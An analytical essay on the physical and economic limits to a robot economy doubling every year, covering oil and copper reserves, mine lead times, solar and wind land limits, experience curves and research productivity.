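Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil. The first doubling would therefore leave the world with 20–30% of its recoverable oil, nearly all of it from the expensive end of that list. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion remain. Oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion more, which would make a fivefold expansion borderline feasible geologically. Binder rules out a tenfold expansion on oil under any assumptions about resources.

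The other fuels would last longer. The world has used about 16% of its recoverable natural gas, which would run short when the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longest. People have mined about 400 billion tonnes of a total of more than 10,000 billion. Deeper mines cost much more, though, and the average coal mine in China is already 600 metres deep. The main limit on coal is still the carbon dioxide from burning it.

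A flat price index for 65 resources can therefore conceal the one that matters most for growth, at least until builders switch to electricity.

### Does technology improve by the year or by the doubling?

The price and ore records come from a slowly growing economy. Copper output grew about 2% a year between 1990 and 2010, a rate that doubles output every 35 years. Miners had decades to find new deposits, design better machines and adjust to higher prices, while a robot economy might have to do as much in a year.

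How well the record carries over depends on what drove the improvement. Since 1900, the cost of handling a tonne of copper ore has fallen about fourfold, while output has doubled a little over five times. That is an improvement of about 1.1% a year, or a fall in cost of about 23% for each doubling of output. The past cannot separate the two, because time and output rose together, but they give very different forecasts for an economy that doubles every year:

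- If miners improve with each doubling of output, copper mines in a tenfold economy would need about 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as now, instead of 3.3 times.
- If they improve with each passing year, the same mines would need about 3.2 times as much, because only three or four years would have gone by.

Iron would become cheaper to mine in the first case and slightly more expensive in the second. Both forecasts assume that the cost savings came from using less capital. But many came from replacing miners with larger trucks and shovels, and a robot economy has no reason to repeat that change, so even the first forecast may be too optimistic.

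Schwerhoff and Stuermer's model belongs with the first case by assumption. Its firms fund research from current output, so faster growth funds more research. They also invent a technology, build the machine and mine the ore in the same period, so supply responds to demand without delay. The price cycles suggest that the actual delay is long, since the cycle that started in 1996 took 14 years to peak. AI researchers might well shorten the time that invention takes, but part of that time is spent digging test pits and running mills, which faster thinking does not speed up by itself.

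### How long it takes to open a mine

A critic in the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's note argued that innovation was beside the point, because even with existing technology miners normally need more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. The critic added that commodity booms and busts last about as long. Digital Watch's *Geopolitics of Materials* summarises a session in which Jonathan Price, who runs a large mining company, similarly said that a new mine takes 10 to 20 years, compared with one to three for a data centre. He expects copper demand to double by 2035 and supply to fall 30% short.

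Davidson replied that robots can build many mines at once. If a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, builders can open eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. He also asked how much of the delay came from bureaucracy, and how much faster robots could build a mine by working around the clock with ten times the budget.

If an economy doubles every year and mines take three years to build, the capacity under construction has to be 7 times the capacity in operation. If planning and building together take 4.4 years, the critic's figure, it has to be about 20 times. That is expensive but possible, because metal mines are a small part of all capital. But if the whole process, including exploration, took more than 14 years, miners would need about 20,000 times today's capacity in development, most of it still at the exploration stage.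 The argument therefore works for construction but not for the whole process, unless robots can explore much faster than people do.

On Binder's figures, known copper deposits would cover the first doubling of the economy and most of the second. The first would take about 800 million tonnes of new copper, and known reserves are 980 million. The second would bring the total to 2,400 million, slightly more than all the copper geologists have identified. Exploration for the third doubling would have to start before the first was finished, or builders would have to rely more on aluminium. These copper requirements are probably overestimates, since a growing robot economy would not need to duplicate the copper in people's houses.

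The first doubling has a different problem, which is the time it takes to open mines. Those 800 million tonnes equal about 35 years of today's mine output. To deliver them in four years, mines would have to produce nearly nine times as much as they do now, and most of the new mines would take more than four years to plan and build at present speeds. Lead times would therefore matter most at the start. Once enough mines were under construction, lead times would add the same delay to each doubling without making each one longer than the last.

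## Surveys of land and sites: how fast quality falls

Builders tend to use the best sites first, just as miners dig the best ore first. But sites don't run out the way mines do. A solar farm in the sunniest desert keeps producing as the economy expands, and only newer farms have to be built in worse places. Surveys of land, sunshine and wind show how much worse those places are.

### Ricardo's three grades of land

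The economist David Ricardo gave an example with three grades of farmland in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). With the same capital and labour, farmers harvest 100 quarters (an old measure of volume) of corn from the best plot, 90 from the next and 80 from the poorest. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent for it, because a farmer can move to a free plot.

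Once feeding the population requires second-grade land, a farmer does equally well by growing 90 quarters there rent-free or by growing 100 on the best land and paying its owner 10. Competition for the best land therefore pushes its rent up to 10. When farmers start using third-grade land, the rent on each of the first two grades rises by 10.

| Grades in use | Harvest on the newest plot | Average harvest | Rent on the best plot | Rent on the second plot |
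|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Best and second | 90 | 95 | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 80 | 90 | 20 | 10 |

Scarcity causes rent, and Ricardo pointed out that corn would be no cheaper if landowners gave up their rent. But how landowners use the rent affects growth. When all three grades are in use and every owner reinvests the rent, the economy has 10% less to invest per plot than when it farmed only the best land. If owners spend the rent on themselves, farmers have only 80 quarters per plot to reinvest, 20% less than on the best land alone.

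Farmers can also use good land more intensively. In Ricardo's example, doubling the capital on the best plot adds 85 quarters, more than the same capital would produce on third-grade land. Better methods can make the poorest land unnecessary, and rents then fall.

### Supply curves

Engineers apply the same idea with a supply curve, which ranks sites from cheapest to most expensive and shows how much capacity builders could add at each cost. *Solar Supply Curves*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), does this for American solar power using maps of sunshine, land-use restrictions and cost assumptions.

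Each doubling of the economy needs as many new sites as all the earlier growth put together. Doubling times therefore depend on how much the cost of a site rises each time the number in use doubles. The arithmetic is the same as for more expensive materials, but power can have a larger effect. If power makes up a third of the cost of new capacity, and power from new sites costs 10% more with each doubling, the economy takes 38% longer to double after eight doublings. If it costs 30% more each time, a doubling takes 3.4 times as long by then. If the cost doesn't rise, doubling times don't change until the sites run out.

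### Solar: similar sites, limited area

Sunshine varies less between places than ore grades do. A solar panel in Namibia produces a little more than twice as much electricity in a year as one in Ireland. Panels in the best deserts produce roughly 50% more than panels on typical land.

Binder's all-solar economy doubles every 17 months. If that pace depended on the best land, the same economy on typical land would double every 23 months. If land quality fell from best to typical over eight doublings, each doubling would take just under 4% longer than the one before. Solar farms that became 5% cheaper with each doubling would cancel this slowdown.

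The amount of land is a bigger problem than its quality. Binder's estimate of 6,000 terawatts from all the world's land is about 40 watts per square metre, which would mean covering the ground almost completely. American solar farms averaged 5.7 watts per square metre in 2016, partly because they leave gaps between rows to keep panels from shading each other. The table shows how much of the world's land each kind of farm would need, starting from today's energy use of about 20 terawatts.

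| Doublings from today | Energy use | Land needed at 40 watts per square metre | Land needed at 5.7 watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.3% | 2% |
| 3 | 160 TW | 3% | 19% |
| 5 | 640 TW | 11% | 75% |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 21% | More than all of it |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 86% | More than all of it |

At the density of the 2016 solar farms, land would run out after five or six doublings instead of eight. Even with tightly packed panels, five doublings would take about as much land as the world's crops do now, or about 1.7 times the area of the Sahara. So even if panels went in deserts first, the economy would be competing with farms, forests and towns for land well before it ran out of sunny places.

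### Wind: large farms slow their own wind

Wind farms need much more land than solar farms for the same output. American wind farms averaged 0.9 watts per square metre in 2016, and the largest produced the least per square metre. Kleidon (2020), in *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere*, reports that small farms in prominent places can yield more than 6 watts per square metre, while US measurements show yields falling to about 0.5 watts per square metre once farms cover more than about 100 square kilometres.

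A small wind farm gets most of its energy from wind blowing in across its upwind edge. A farm ten times as long gets no more through that edge, so it depends more on energy mixing down slowly from the faster air above. By Kleidon's formula, the edge supplies ten times as much energy as the air above for a farm 10 km long, the same amount at 100 km and a tenth as much at 1,000 km. The atmosphere turns less than 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs into wind energy, or about 2 watts per square metre. Friction uses up most of that however many turbines people build, and Kleidon calculates that turbines could capture at most 26%.

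This gives a limit of about 0.5 watts per square metre over large areas. Wind turbines on all the world's land would supply about 75 terawatts, enough for just under two doublings of present energy use. Covering the oceans as well would allow fewer than four doublings in total.

Packing wind turbines more closely brings diminishing returns, just as adding capital to Ricardo's best plot does. Quiñones, Siguenza-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Wake effects in a 100 GW North Sea offshore wind scenario*, cite simulations in which raising the density from 3.5 to 10 megawatts per square kilometre lowered average output from 51.8% of full capacity to 38.2%. Nearly three times as much capacity produced about twice as much power. Each added megawatt of capacity raised average output by about 0.31 megawatts, about 60% of what each megawatt produced at the lower density.

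In *A theoretical upper limit for offshore wind energy extraction*, Simão Ferreira, Larsen and Sørensen (2025) derived a formula for the most that an offshore wind farm can produce. They compared it with records from 72 European farms, covering 420 years of operation in total. On average, the farms delivered 89% of the predicted output, about what one would expect after breakdowns, maintenance and cable losses. Six of the nine national plans and projects they examined assumed at least 13% more output than the formula allows after such losses. The Dutch plan assumed that turbines would average 51.5% of capacity, while the formula gives 34.6%.

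The planned farms are expected to yield 2.0 to 4.5 watts per square metre, several times Kleidon's limit. The two results are compatible because each plan covers at most about 1,400 square kilometres and can draw on wind from outside that area. The formula also treats the strength of the wind high above the farm as fixed, which is reasonable for one farm but not for turbines across a whole continent. In simulations for *Ocean Wave-Driven Variability During Offshore Wind Farm Expansion*, the loss levelled off after about ten rows of turbines.

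Better machines can hide the decline for a while. In another simulation that Quiñones and colleagues cite, expanding North Sea wind power to 92 gigawatts reduced yearly output by more than 5% at 25 of the 69 existing farms. Yet turbines across the whole sea ran at a slightly higher share of capacity, because the new ones were better and stood far apart in windy areas. But 92 gigawatts would supply only about 0.2% of the world's energy use, so this result is weak evidence about what would happen over several doublings.

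The cost of wind power therefore rises steeply as more of it is built. This would have little effect on a robot economy if solar power were available at a similar cost, because builders would switch to it.

### Sites for factories and data centres

A one-gigawatt data centre fits on about five square kilometres. A solar farm to supply it would cover 25 square kilometres at Binder's density and 175 at the density of the 2016 farms. Factories use less power per square metre than data centres, but for both, land for the power supply matters more than land for the building. Plants can spend less on long power lines by moving next to the solar panels, as the payback calculations showed, but they still need water, level ground and a way to ship heavy goods.

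- **Water.** Desalinating enough seawater to cool the data centre by evaporation would use about 0.5% of its own electricity, and pumping the water 500 metres uphill would use about another 0.25%.
- **Flat land.** Levelling a square kilometre with a 5% slope means moving about 6 million cubic metres of earth. At $5–10 per cubic metre, that costs $30–60 million, around 1% of the price of a factory complex worth several billion dollars. Building on terraces would cut the cost further.
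- **Ports.** Few coasts have natural deep harbours, but engineers can make them. Rotterdam's latest port extension, Maasvlakte 2, added about 20 square kilometres of land where there had been open sea.

These sums suggest that the quality of industrial sites falls fairly slowly as the best ones are used up, at least near coasts. Most of the extra cost of a worse site is for digging, pumping and building, which would get cheaper if robots did the work. A site deep inland would also need railways or roads for its materials. In the first few years, the wait for a grid connection may matter more than the quality of the land.

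### How Britain escaped its land limit

The best historical evidence of land limiting a whole economy comes from England. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used records of wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose because each worker had more land. Wages fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If production methods had improved, the same number of people would have earned more, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600.

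They estimate that before the Industrial Revolution, 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54%, which means a β of 0.54 in the growth theory section. If a robot economy depended on land that heavily and its technology didn't improve, its growth rate would fall by 31% with each doubling of capital, compared with 3.4% at a β of 0.05.

After 1760, England's population and capital grew quickly, but land rents rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that production became less dependent on land, and estimate that β was 0.29 by 1860. The main cause was coal. In 1560, coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales. Most of the rest came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, which all need land. By 1850, coal supplied 92%.

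According to the essay *Explosive growth from substitution*, this replacement of land would have caused the acceleration in growth even without other improvements. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration to it, but they also find that productivity growth rose from 2% to 5% per decade.

England's case supports both sides of the argument about robot economies, because land held the country back for centuries and then a new technology loosened the limit. However, coal came from an underground stock, while a robot economy that gave up fossil fuels would go back to collecting energy from the surface. It would be far more efficient, since a solar farm yields more than ten times as much energy per square metre as a wood cut for fuel. Britain could also import food and cotton, but an economy that already used the whole Earth would have nowhere to import from.

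The escape from the limits of land was also slow. Coal use rose twentyfold between 1700 and 1850, which is between four and five doublings in 150 years. If a robot economy doubled every year, a replacement for land would need to spread more than thirty times as fast.

### What surveys leave out

Land for solar power has a nearly flat supply curve, but it runs out after five to eight doublings, depending on how tightly builders pack the panels. Wind's supply curve is steep almost from the start. Water and building land have fairly flat curves because builders can improve a poor site at modest cost.

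These surveys reflect today's technology, and NREL (2024) notes that estimates of renewable potential need frequent updating as technology advances, costs fall and views change about which land developers can use. Surveys usually exclude places that are expensive to reach or build on, such as steep slopes, deserts without roads and the open sea. Cheap robot construction could make many of them usable. Covering the oceans with panels as densely as the land would add nearly two doublings, but floating panels would have to survive storms and salt, and nobody has built them on close to that scale. The extra energy would also add to the heat problem described earlier.

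Surveys can also be too optimistic, because they often measure each site as if it had no neighbours. Kleidon compares two ways of estimating how much power turbines could produce over large areas. Estimates that use observed wind speeds give 4.3 to 6.2 watts per square metre, while models in which the turbines slow the wind give 0.3 to 0.6. The estimates from observed wind speeds are about ten times higher, so a survey that relied on them would predict more than three doublings that could not happen.

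## Statistics on falling costs with experience and scale

Worse ore and sites make new capacity more expensive as an economy grows, but experience in building it makes it cheaper. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law, and have found it in many other industries. Davidson and Hadshar's forecast of ever faster doublings depends on this pattern.

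### The formula

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20%. A company whose 1,000th robot costs $100,000 to make would spend $80,000 on its 2,000th, $64,000 on its 4,000th and $51,000 on its 8,000th. The cost halves after 1/b doublings, or about three in this case.

The exponent b equals 1/n, where n is the number of doublings that halve the cost of capital, as in the growth theory section. Doubling times lengthen only if land's share of income is larger than b.

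Wright's 20% fall in costs per doubling applied to labour. Raw-material costs in his data fell by only about 5% per doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), possibly because they were already near their minimum. At that rate, costs take nearly 14 doublings to halve. Labour in a robot economy is cheap from the start, so the 5% figure may be more relevant.

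### Bigger plants

Larger plants can also cost less per unit of capacity, even when their builders have learned little. Chemical engineers estimate the cost of a new plant with the six-tenths rule, under which cost rises with about the 0.6 power of capacity. Doubling the capacity multiplies the cost by 1.52, so each unit of capacity costs 24% less. This is mostly due to geometry, since the steel needed for a tank grows with its surface area, while the amount it holds grows with its volume.

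The rule works for plants made mainly of tanks, pipes and furnaces, up to the largest vessel that makers can build, move and run safely. Past that size, engineers install a second identical unit, and cost rises in proportion to capacity. The largest coal-fired generating units have stayed near 1,300 megawatts since the early 1970s. Aluminium smelters, which consist of long rows of identical cells, gain much less from size.

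If an industry's best plant size is 16 times the size of its present plants, four doublings of output would let it build plants of that size and cut their cost per unit of capacity by two-thirds. Six more doublings would give it 64 times as many plants, without further savings from plant size. Larger plants therefore speed up a robot economy's growth only once, and mostly in young industries such as robot parts. Steelmakers already run many plants close to the best size.

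### Two laws that fit equally well

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and output for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared formulas by hindcasting, fitting each one to the early years and checking its forecasts against the later ones. Besides Wright's law, they tested a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output, and a formula based on yearly output alone, which represents economies of scale.

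Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecasts based on yearly output alone were slightly worse over short periods, so the researchers think that learning and scale both matter. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and the two laws' errors were usually in the same direction.

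As with copper mining, the two laws are hard to tell apart because output in almost every industry grew at a fairly steady rate. But they give very different forecasts for a robot economy. An industry that grows 3% a year increases its output 19-fold in a century, a little over four doublings. Suppose its costs fall 1.5% a year, or 78% over the century. A robot economy that doubled every year would increase its output by as much in just over four years. If costs depend on experience, they would fall by 78% in that time and growth would become 4.5 times as fast. If costs depend on the calendar, they would fall by 6%.

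### What wartime factories learned

To separate the effect of experience on costs from that of time, researchers need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*) used American arms production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely decided what factories made. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and soon cut back sharply. Labour hours per car kept falling even after the cutback, which suggests that experience mattered more than the rate of output.

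An ordinary experience curve can show learning where there is none, because lower prices attract buyers. Lafond and colleagues illustrate this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. In one example, outside inventions cut a product's cost by 3% a year and its makers learn nothing from making it. If demand grows 5% a year by itself and another 1.5% for each 1% fall in price, output grows 9.5% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative output would then show a 20% fall per doubling, the same as Wright's.

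The wartime data come in three sets: monthly labour hours for 152 types of aircraft, ship and vehicle; early and late unit costs for 523 products; and price indices for War Department contracts. For each set, Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in cost came with experience and how much with time alone. The table converts their estimates into falls in cost per doubling of experience and per year.

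| Data | Fall per doubling of experience | Doublings needed to halve | Extra fall per year from time alone | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 4.6 | 23% | 33% |
| Unit costs of products | 4% | 18 | 5% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 9 | 5% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. This supports Davidson and Hadshar on the main point, since producing more made things cheaper. But unit costs and contract prices fell far more slowly with experience than labour hours did, and a robot economy needs everything that goes into a machine, not just the labour. Some of the labour savings did not come from learning. Lafond and colleagues cite research on Liberty cargo ships that found labour productivity rose mostly because shipyards had more equipment.

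Monthly output had almost no effect on cost after adjusting for experience and time. This is weak evidence against economies of scale, because running an existing factory faster is different from building a larger one.

The estimates have wide margins of error and vary a great deal between products. Prices of clothing and other common goods rose during the war. Contracts that let firms recover their costs gave them little reason to reduce spending, so learning may be faster in peacetime.

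It is also unclear what "time" stands for. If it stands for ideas from other industries, a robot economy would speed those up too. Lafond and colleagues looked for an effect from other industries by adding total war production to their equations, but found no consistent one. If it stands for research, any speedup depends on how much more AI researchers could discover in a year.

### Most costs do not fall

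*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of Wright's law that also gives a margin of error. Earlier tests compared about 6,000 of the method's forecasts for 50 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead, with what happened, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. But the forecasts depend on an assumption about future output.

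The costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have fallen by roughly 10% a year for decades. However, Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed about level after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago. Nuclear power has become more expensive, and carbon capture has not got cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

A price that stays level after inflation still implies some progress, because the inflation adjustment compares each product with others whose makers were also improving. But level prices mean that the average industry's costs should not be expected to fall like solar power's. Most of what a robot economy builds would come from ordinary industries such as metals, machinery and construction.

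### Batteries, solar power and robots in 2025 and 2026

Average battery pack prices fell about 16% a year between 2010 and 2025, from $1,474 to $108 per kilowatt-hour, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. According to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), prices fell in 2025 even though battery metals became more expensive, partly because manufacturers had more factories than they needed.

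In 2026 battery pack prices rose 5% to $117 per kWh, only the second increase since 2010. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports a 23% rise for stationary storage racks but only 2% for car batteries. North American buyers paid 65% more than Chinese ones because of tariffs, taxes and the cost of building local supply chains. In IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026), a Chinese news report, BloombergNEF analyst Evelina Stoikou says such disturbances rarely change the trend over five to ten years.

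These swings show that price is an imperfect measure of learning. A glut lowers prices and a shortage raises them, even if each battery takes the same materials and machine time to make. A robot economy's growth depends on how much material and machine time production takes.

Solar output grew 44% a year for 30 years, so a 10% yearly fall in cost equals about 18% per doubling, close to Wright's figure. Progress has recently been slower. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, power from new large solar farms cost about 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, slightly more than the year before, even though world solar capacity grew by about a third. Panels are now so cheap that frames, wiring, land and installation make up much of the bill. Robots could do the installation, but the land and metal would still cost money.

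The evidence for robots is poor. Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data. They cite an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that costs halve with every doubling, but ARK does not publish its raw data. They also cite Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall 15–20% a year and then found them falling 40% a year. Even if both are right, these rates may not last, because costs often fall fastest when a product is new and few people make it.

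### From cheaper robots to faster growth

Davidson and Hadshar reason that halving the cost of robots would double their growth rate, so they looked at how many doublings halve costs in related industries. Their ranges are 1–2.5 for computer hardware, 1–10 for chemicals and 2–10 for energy. The figure is 3 for the whole American economy and 0.2 for computer chips, which they treat as an outlier. They base their estimate of 1–5 doublings on these figures.

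The ranges for hardware, chemicals and energy come from Nagy and colleagues' data, so they include every cost change over time, whether or not experience caused it. They are also measured in money, and some of the savings were in wages. The figure for the whole economy is based on doublings of research spending rather than of machines, so Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that robot research doubles whenever the robot stock does. The wartime estimates for total costs, 9 and 18 doublings, imply slower improvement than anything in their range of one to five.

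### Thirty doublings or nine

Davidson and Hadshar also count about 30 doublings of humanoid robots before the Earth could hold no more. They calculate that if costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time would fall a thousandfold by then, from a year to about nine hours.

But the economy's energy use can double only about nine times before reaching the same ceiling. The table gives the doubling time at the ceiling for both numbers of doublings, assuming the first doubling takes a year and neither land nor lags slow growth. The last three rows use the wartime estimates and Wright's figure for raw materials.

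| Doublings needed to halve cost | Final doubling time after 30 doublings | Final doubling time after 9 doublings | Time for all 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under a second | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6.5 weeks | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 6 days | 15 weeks | 5.5 years |
| 9 (wartime contract prices) | 6 weeks | 6 months | 6.8 years |
| 14 (Wright's raw materials) | 11 weeks | 8 months | 7.4 years |
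| 18 (wartime unit costs) | 4 months | 8.5 months | 7.8 years |

With nine doublings, the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range gives a final doubling time of 6.5 weeks, about the same as their figure for rats in good conditions. That is still very fast growth, but the doubling time is about 120 times as long as their own calculation suggests. The 17 hours in the top row is impossible for a solar-powered economy of the kind Binder describes, because its power system would need at least about three days to generate the energy used to build it.

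The count of 30 is reasonable for humanoid robots themselves, but robots are a small part of the cost of new capacity. In Binder's calculation, making robots and computing free would raise the growth rate by only about 8%.

Experience also grows more slowly than the stock at first. If capital has been growing 3% a year and wearing out at 6%, people have built three times the current stock, so doubling the stock adds only a third to their experience. Over nine doublings of the stock, experience doubles about 7.4 times, which raises the 6.5 weeks in the table to about nine.

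Two things could make the final doublings faster. Better energy efficiency might let output double 13 times under the same ceiling, which would shorten the 6.5 weeks to about 2.5, though there is less room for this in metal and machinery than in services. Engineers could also replace old kinds of capital with new ones. A plastic solar film, for example, would start with almost no cumulative output and could double it far more than nine times. But new technologies usually start out expensive. The cost of solar panels has fallen more than a thousandfold since 1958, but for most of that time they could not compete with coal, so many of the doublings in their output only brought their cost down to that of older ways of making power.

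### Would superintelligence learn faster?

Existing experience curves reflect human learning. A commenter on the Forethought note expected superintelligent AI to have a steeper curve, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice. Davidson instead expected a one-time shift in the curve. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot it made, it would learn as much from making 10 billion robots as people would from making 100 billion. After that, costs would fall by the same percentage per doubling of cumulative production as before. Davidson pointed out that a permanently steeper curve would require AI's learning advantage per robot to keep growing, from tenfold to more than a thousandfold.

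The commenter thought that was quite possible. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson agreed that a better way of learning, like the scientific method when it was new, might be worth a factor of 10,000. If such gains came gradually, they would look like a steeper curve.

Over nine doublings, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the cost curve shifts or steepens. If costs halve every three doublings, a tenfold shift shortens the final doubling time from 6.5 weeks to 3. A steeper curve, on which costs halve every two doublings, shortens it to a little over 2 weeks. After 30 doublings, the doubling time would be four hours with the shift and 16 minutes with the steeper curve.

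A little wartime evidence suggests that the slope depends on the producer. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1945 study of shipbuilding in which the pace of cost reduction varied more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. Davidson responded to a similar point about car companies by arguing that such differences would disappear over several orders of magnitude, but wartime shipbuilding did not last long enough to test this.

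### Do experience curves flatten?

Davidson guessed that experience curves flatten as a technology nears its limits, until research opens up a new technology. A commenter gave the example of firewood. Its price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, even as output rose by orders of magnitude, until people mechanised logging.

Way and colleagues know of no evidence for a fixed minimum cost. Many climate models set one for solar power, but actual costs repeatedly fell below it. All 2,905 model projections for the 2010s had the cost of solar systems falling by less than 6% a year, but it fell by 15% a year. Predictions that costs are about to level off therefore have a poor record, at least for solar panels.

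The cost of electricity from coal fell for part of the twentieth century as engineers improved boilers and turbines, then stopped falling. Fuel made up a growing share of the cost, and the price of coal showed no downward trend. Solar power has no fuel to buy, which may be why its cost kept falling for longer.

Some of a robot economy's costs, chiefly ore and land, would behave like coal's. Suppose land has a 5% share, and the cost of capital halves every three doublings but stops falling after the fifth doubling. Doubling times would shorten from a year to about four and a half months, then lengthen, but only to a little over five months by the time the economy reached the energy ceiling.

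## Data on research effort and on the last tasks to be automated

Some of the savings attributed to practice or the passing of time in experience curves come from research, and research has been getting harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this trend in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). If each improvement takes more effort than the last, better technology may not make up for poorer ore and scarcer land.

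### Measuring research productivity

research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. Spending on laboratory equipment therefore counts as the number of these workers it could have hired.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. Research productivity fell by the same factor, about 7% a year. For the whole American economy, the paper measures technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital don't explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost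 half, so research productivity is 41 times lower, a fall of about 5% a year. Among American manufacturing firms, the average fall was about 8% a year.

These rates of decline look similar, but extra research has a much larger effect on chip density than on technology in the economy as a whole. Chip density rose more than a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each time density doubled, chipmakers needed only about 15% more research to keep it growing at the same rate. For the whole economy, keeping technology growing at the same rate after it doubles takes between eight and nine times as much research. If research effort keeps doubling, technology eventually improves by about a quarter with each doubling.

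Economists dispute this measure of research productivity, and *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) offers a new way to settle the controversy. Some object to measuring progress in percentages. Thomas Philippon found in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity has tended to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Measured that way, research productivity has fallen roughly twelvefold since the 1930s instead of 41-fold. But doubling times depend on percentage gains, so this objection matters little for a robot economy.

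Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues raise a more damaging objection in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They matched patents to American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen and that the relationship between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting had declined. If they are right, Bloom and colleagues blame research for a slowdown that has other causes. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, though, because firms also file them to keep rivals out.

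Bloom and colleagues' case studies cover chips, crops and medicines, but not robots or machine tools, which matter more to a robot economy. The car industry, which uses many industrial robots, is a partial substitute. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1987 and 2017 the productivity of its machines rose at least 5.5 percentage points a year faster than that of its workers, compared with 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. Their data don't include research effort, so they don't show whether the research needed to improve robots is more like that needed to improve chips or that needed to raise the productivity of a whole economy.

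### When the researchers multiply too

Falling research productivity slows progress if the number of researchers stays the same. In a robot economy, the researchers would be AI systems running on chips, and factories could make more chips. The following formula, which Jones and Tonetti use with figures from the 2020 study, shows the effect:

growth rate of technology = constant × research effort ÷ technology³

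Suppose the economy doubles every year and technology starts out improving at about 1% a year, its current rate. The table shows how much technology improves under three assumptions about research.

| Doublings of the economy | Research effort stays at today's level | Research effort doubles with the economy | Research effort starts ten times higher, then doubles with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
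| 1 | 1.01 times today's | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.08 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

In the middle case, there are 512 times as many researchers by the ninth doubling as there are today. Each achieves about a twentieth as much as a researcher does now, but together they improve technology 22 times as fast. Growth can therefore speed up even while research productivity falls sharply.

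The gains come late, however. When land's share of income is 5%, limited land lowers the growth rate by 3.4% with each doubling of the economy. If the number of researchers grows, growth slows slightly over the first two doublings and then accelerates. With a fixed number of researchers, growth keeps slowing, and after nine doublings the growth rate is about a fifth lower than at the start.

The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a year. But they may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is about this problem. Past data can't show how large it is, because steadily rising research effort fits two explanations equally well. Ideas may be getting much harder to find, or only somewhat harder to find while researchers slow each other down.

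If crowding among researchers means that doubling their number multiplies discoveries by only 1.4, the formula still fits the past as long as ideas get harder to find at a correspondingly slower rate. The economy then accelerates to the same long-run pace, a gain of about a quarter per doubling, but much later. After nine doublings, technology is 1.6 times as good as today's instead of 2.8 times.

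### The condition for explosive growth

Epoch AI describes the usual test for whether AI that improves itself would progress ever faster. The returns to research are strong enough for this if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort that produced it. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, chips easily pass the same test, but the American economy as a whole fails it.

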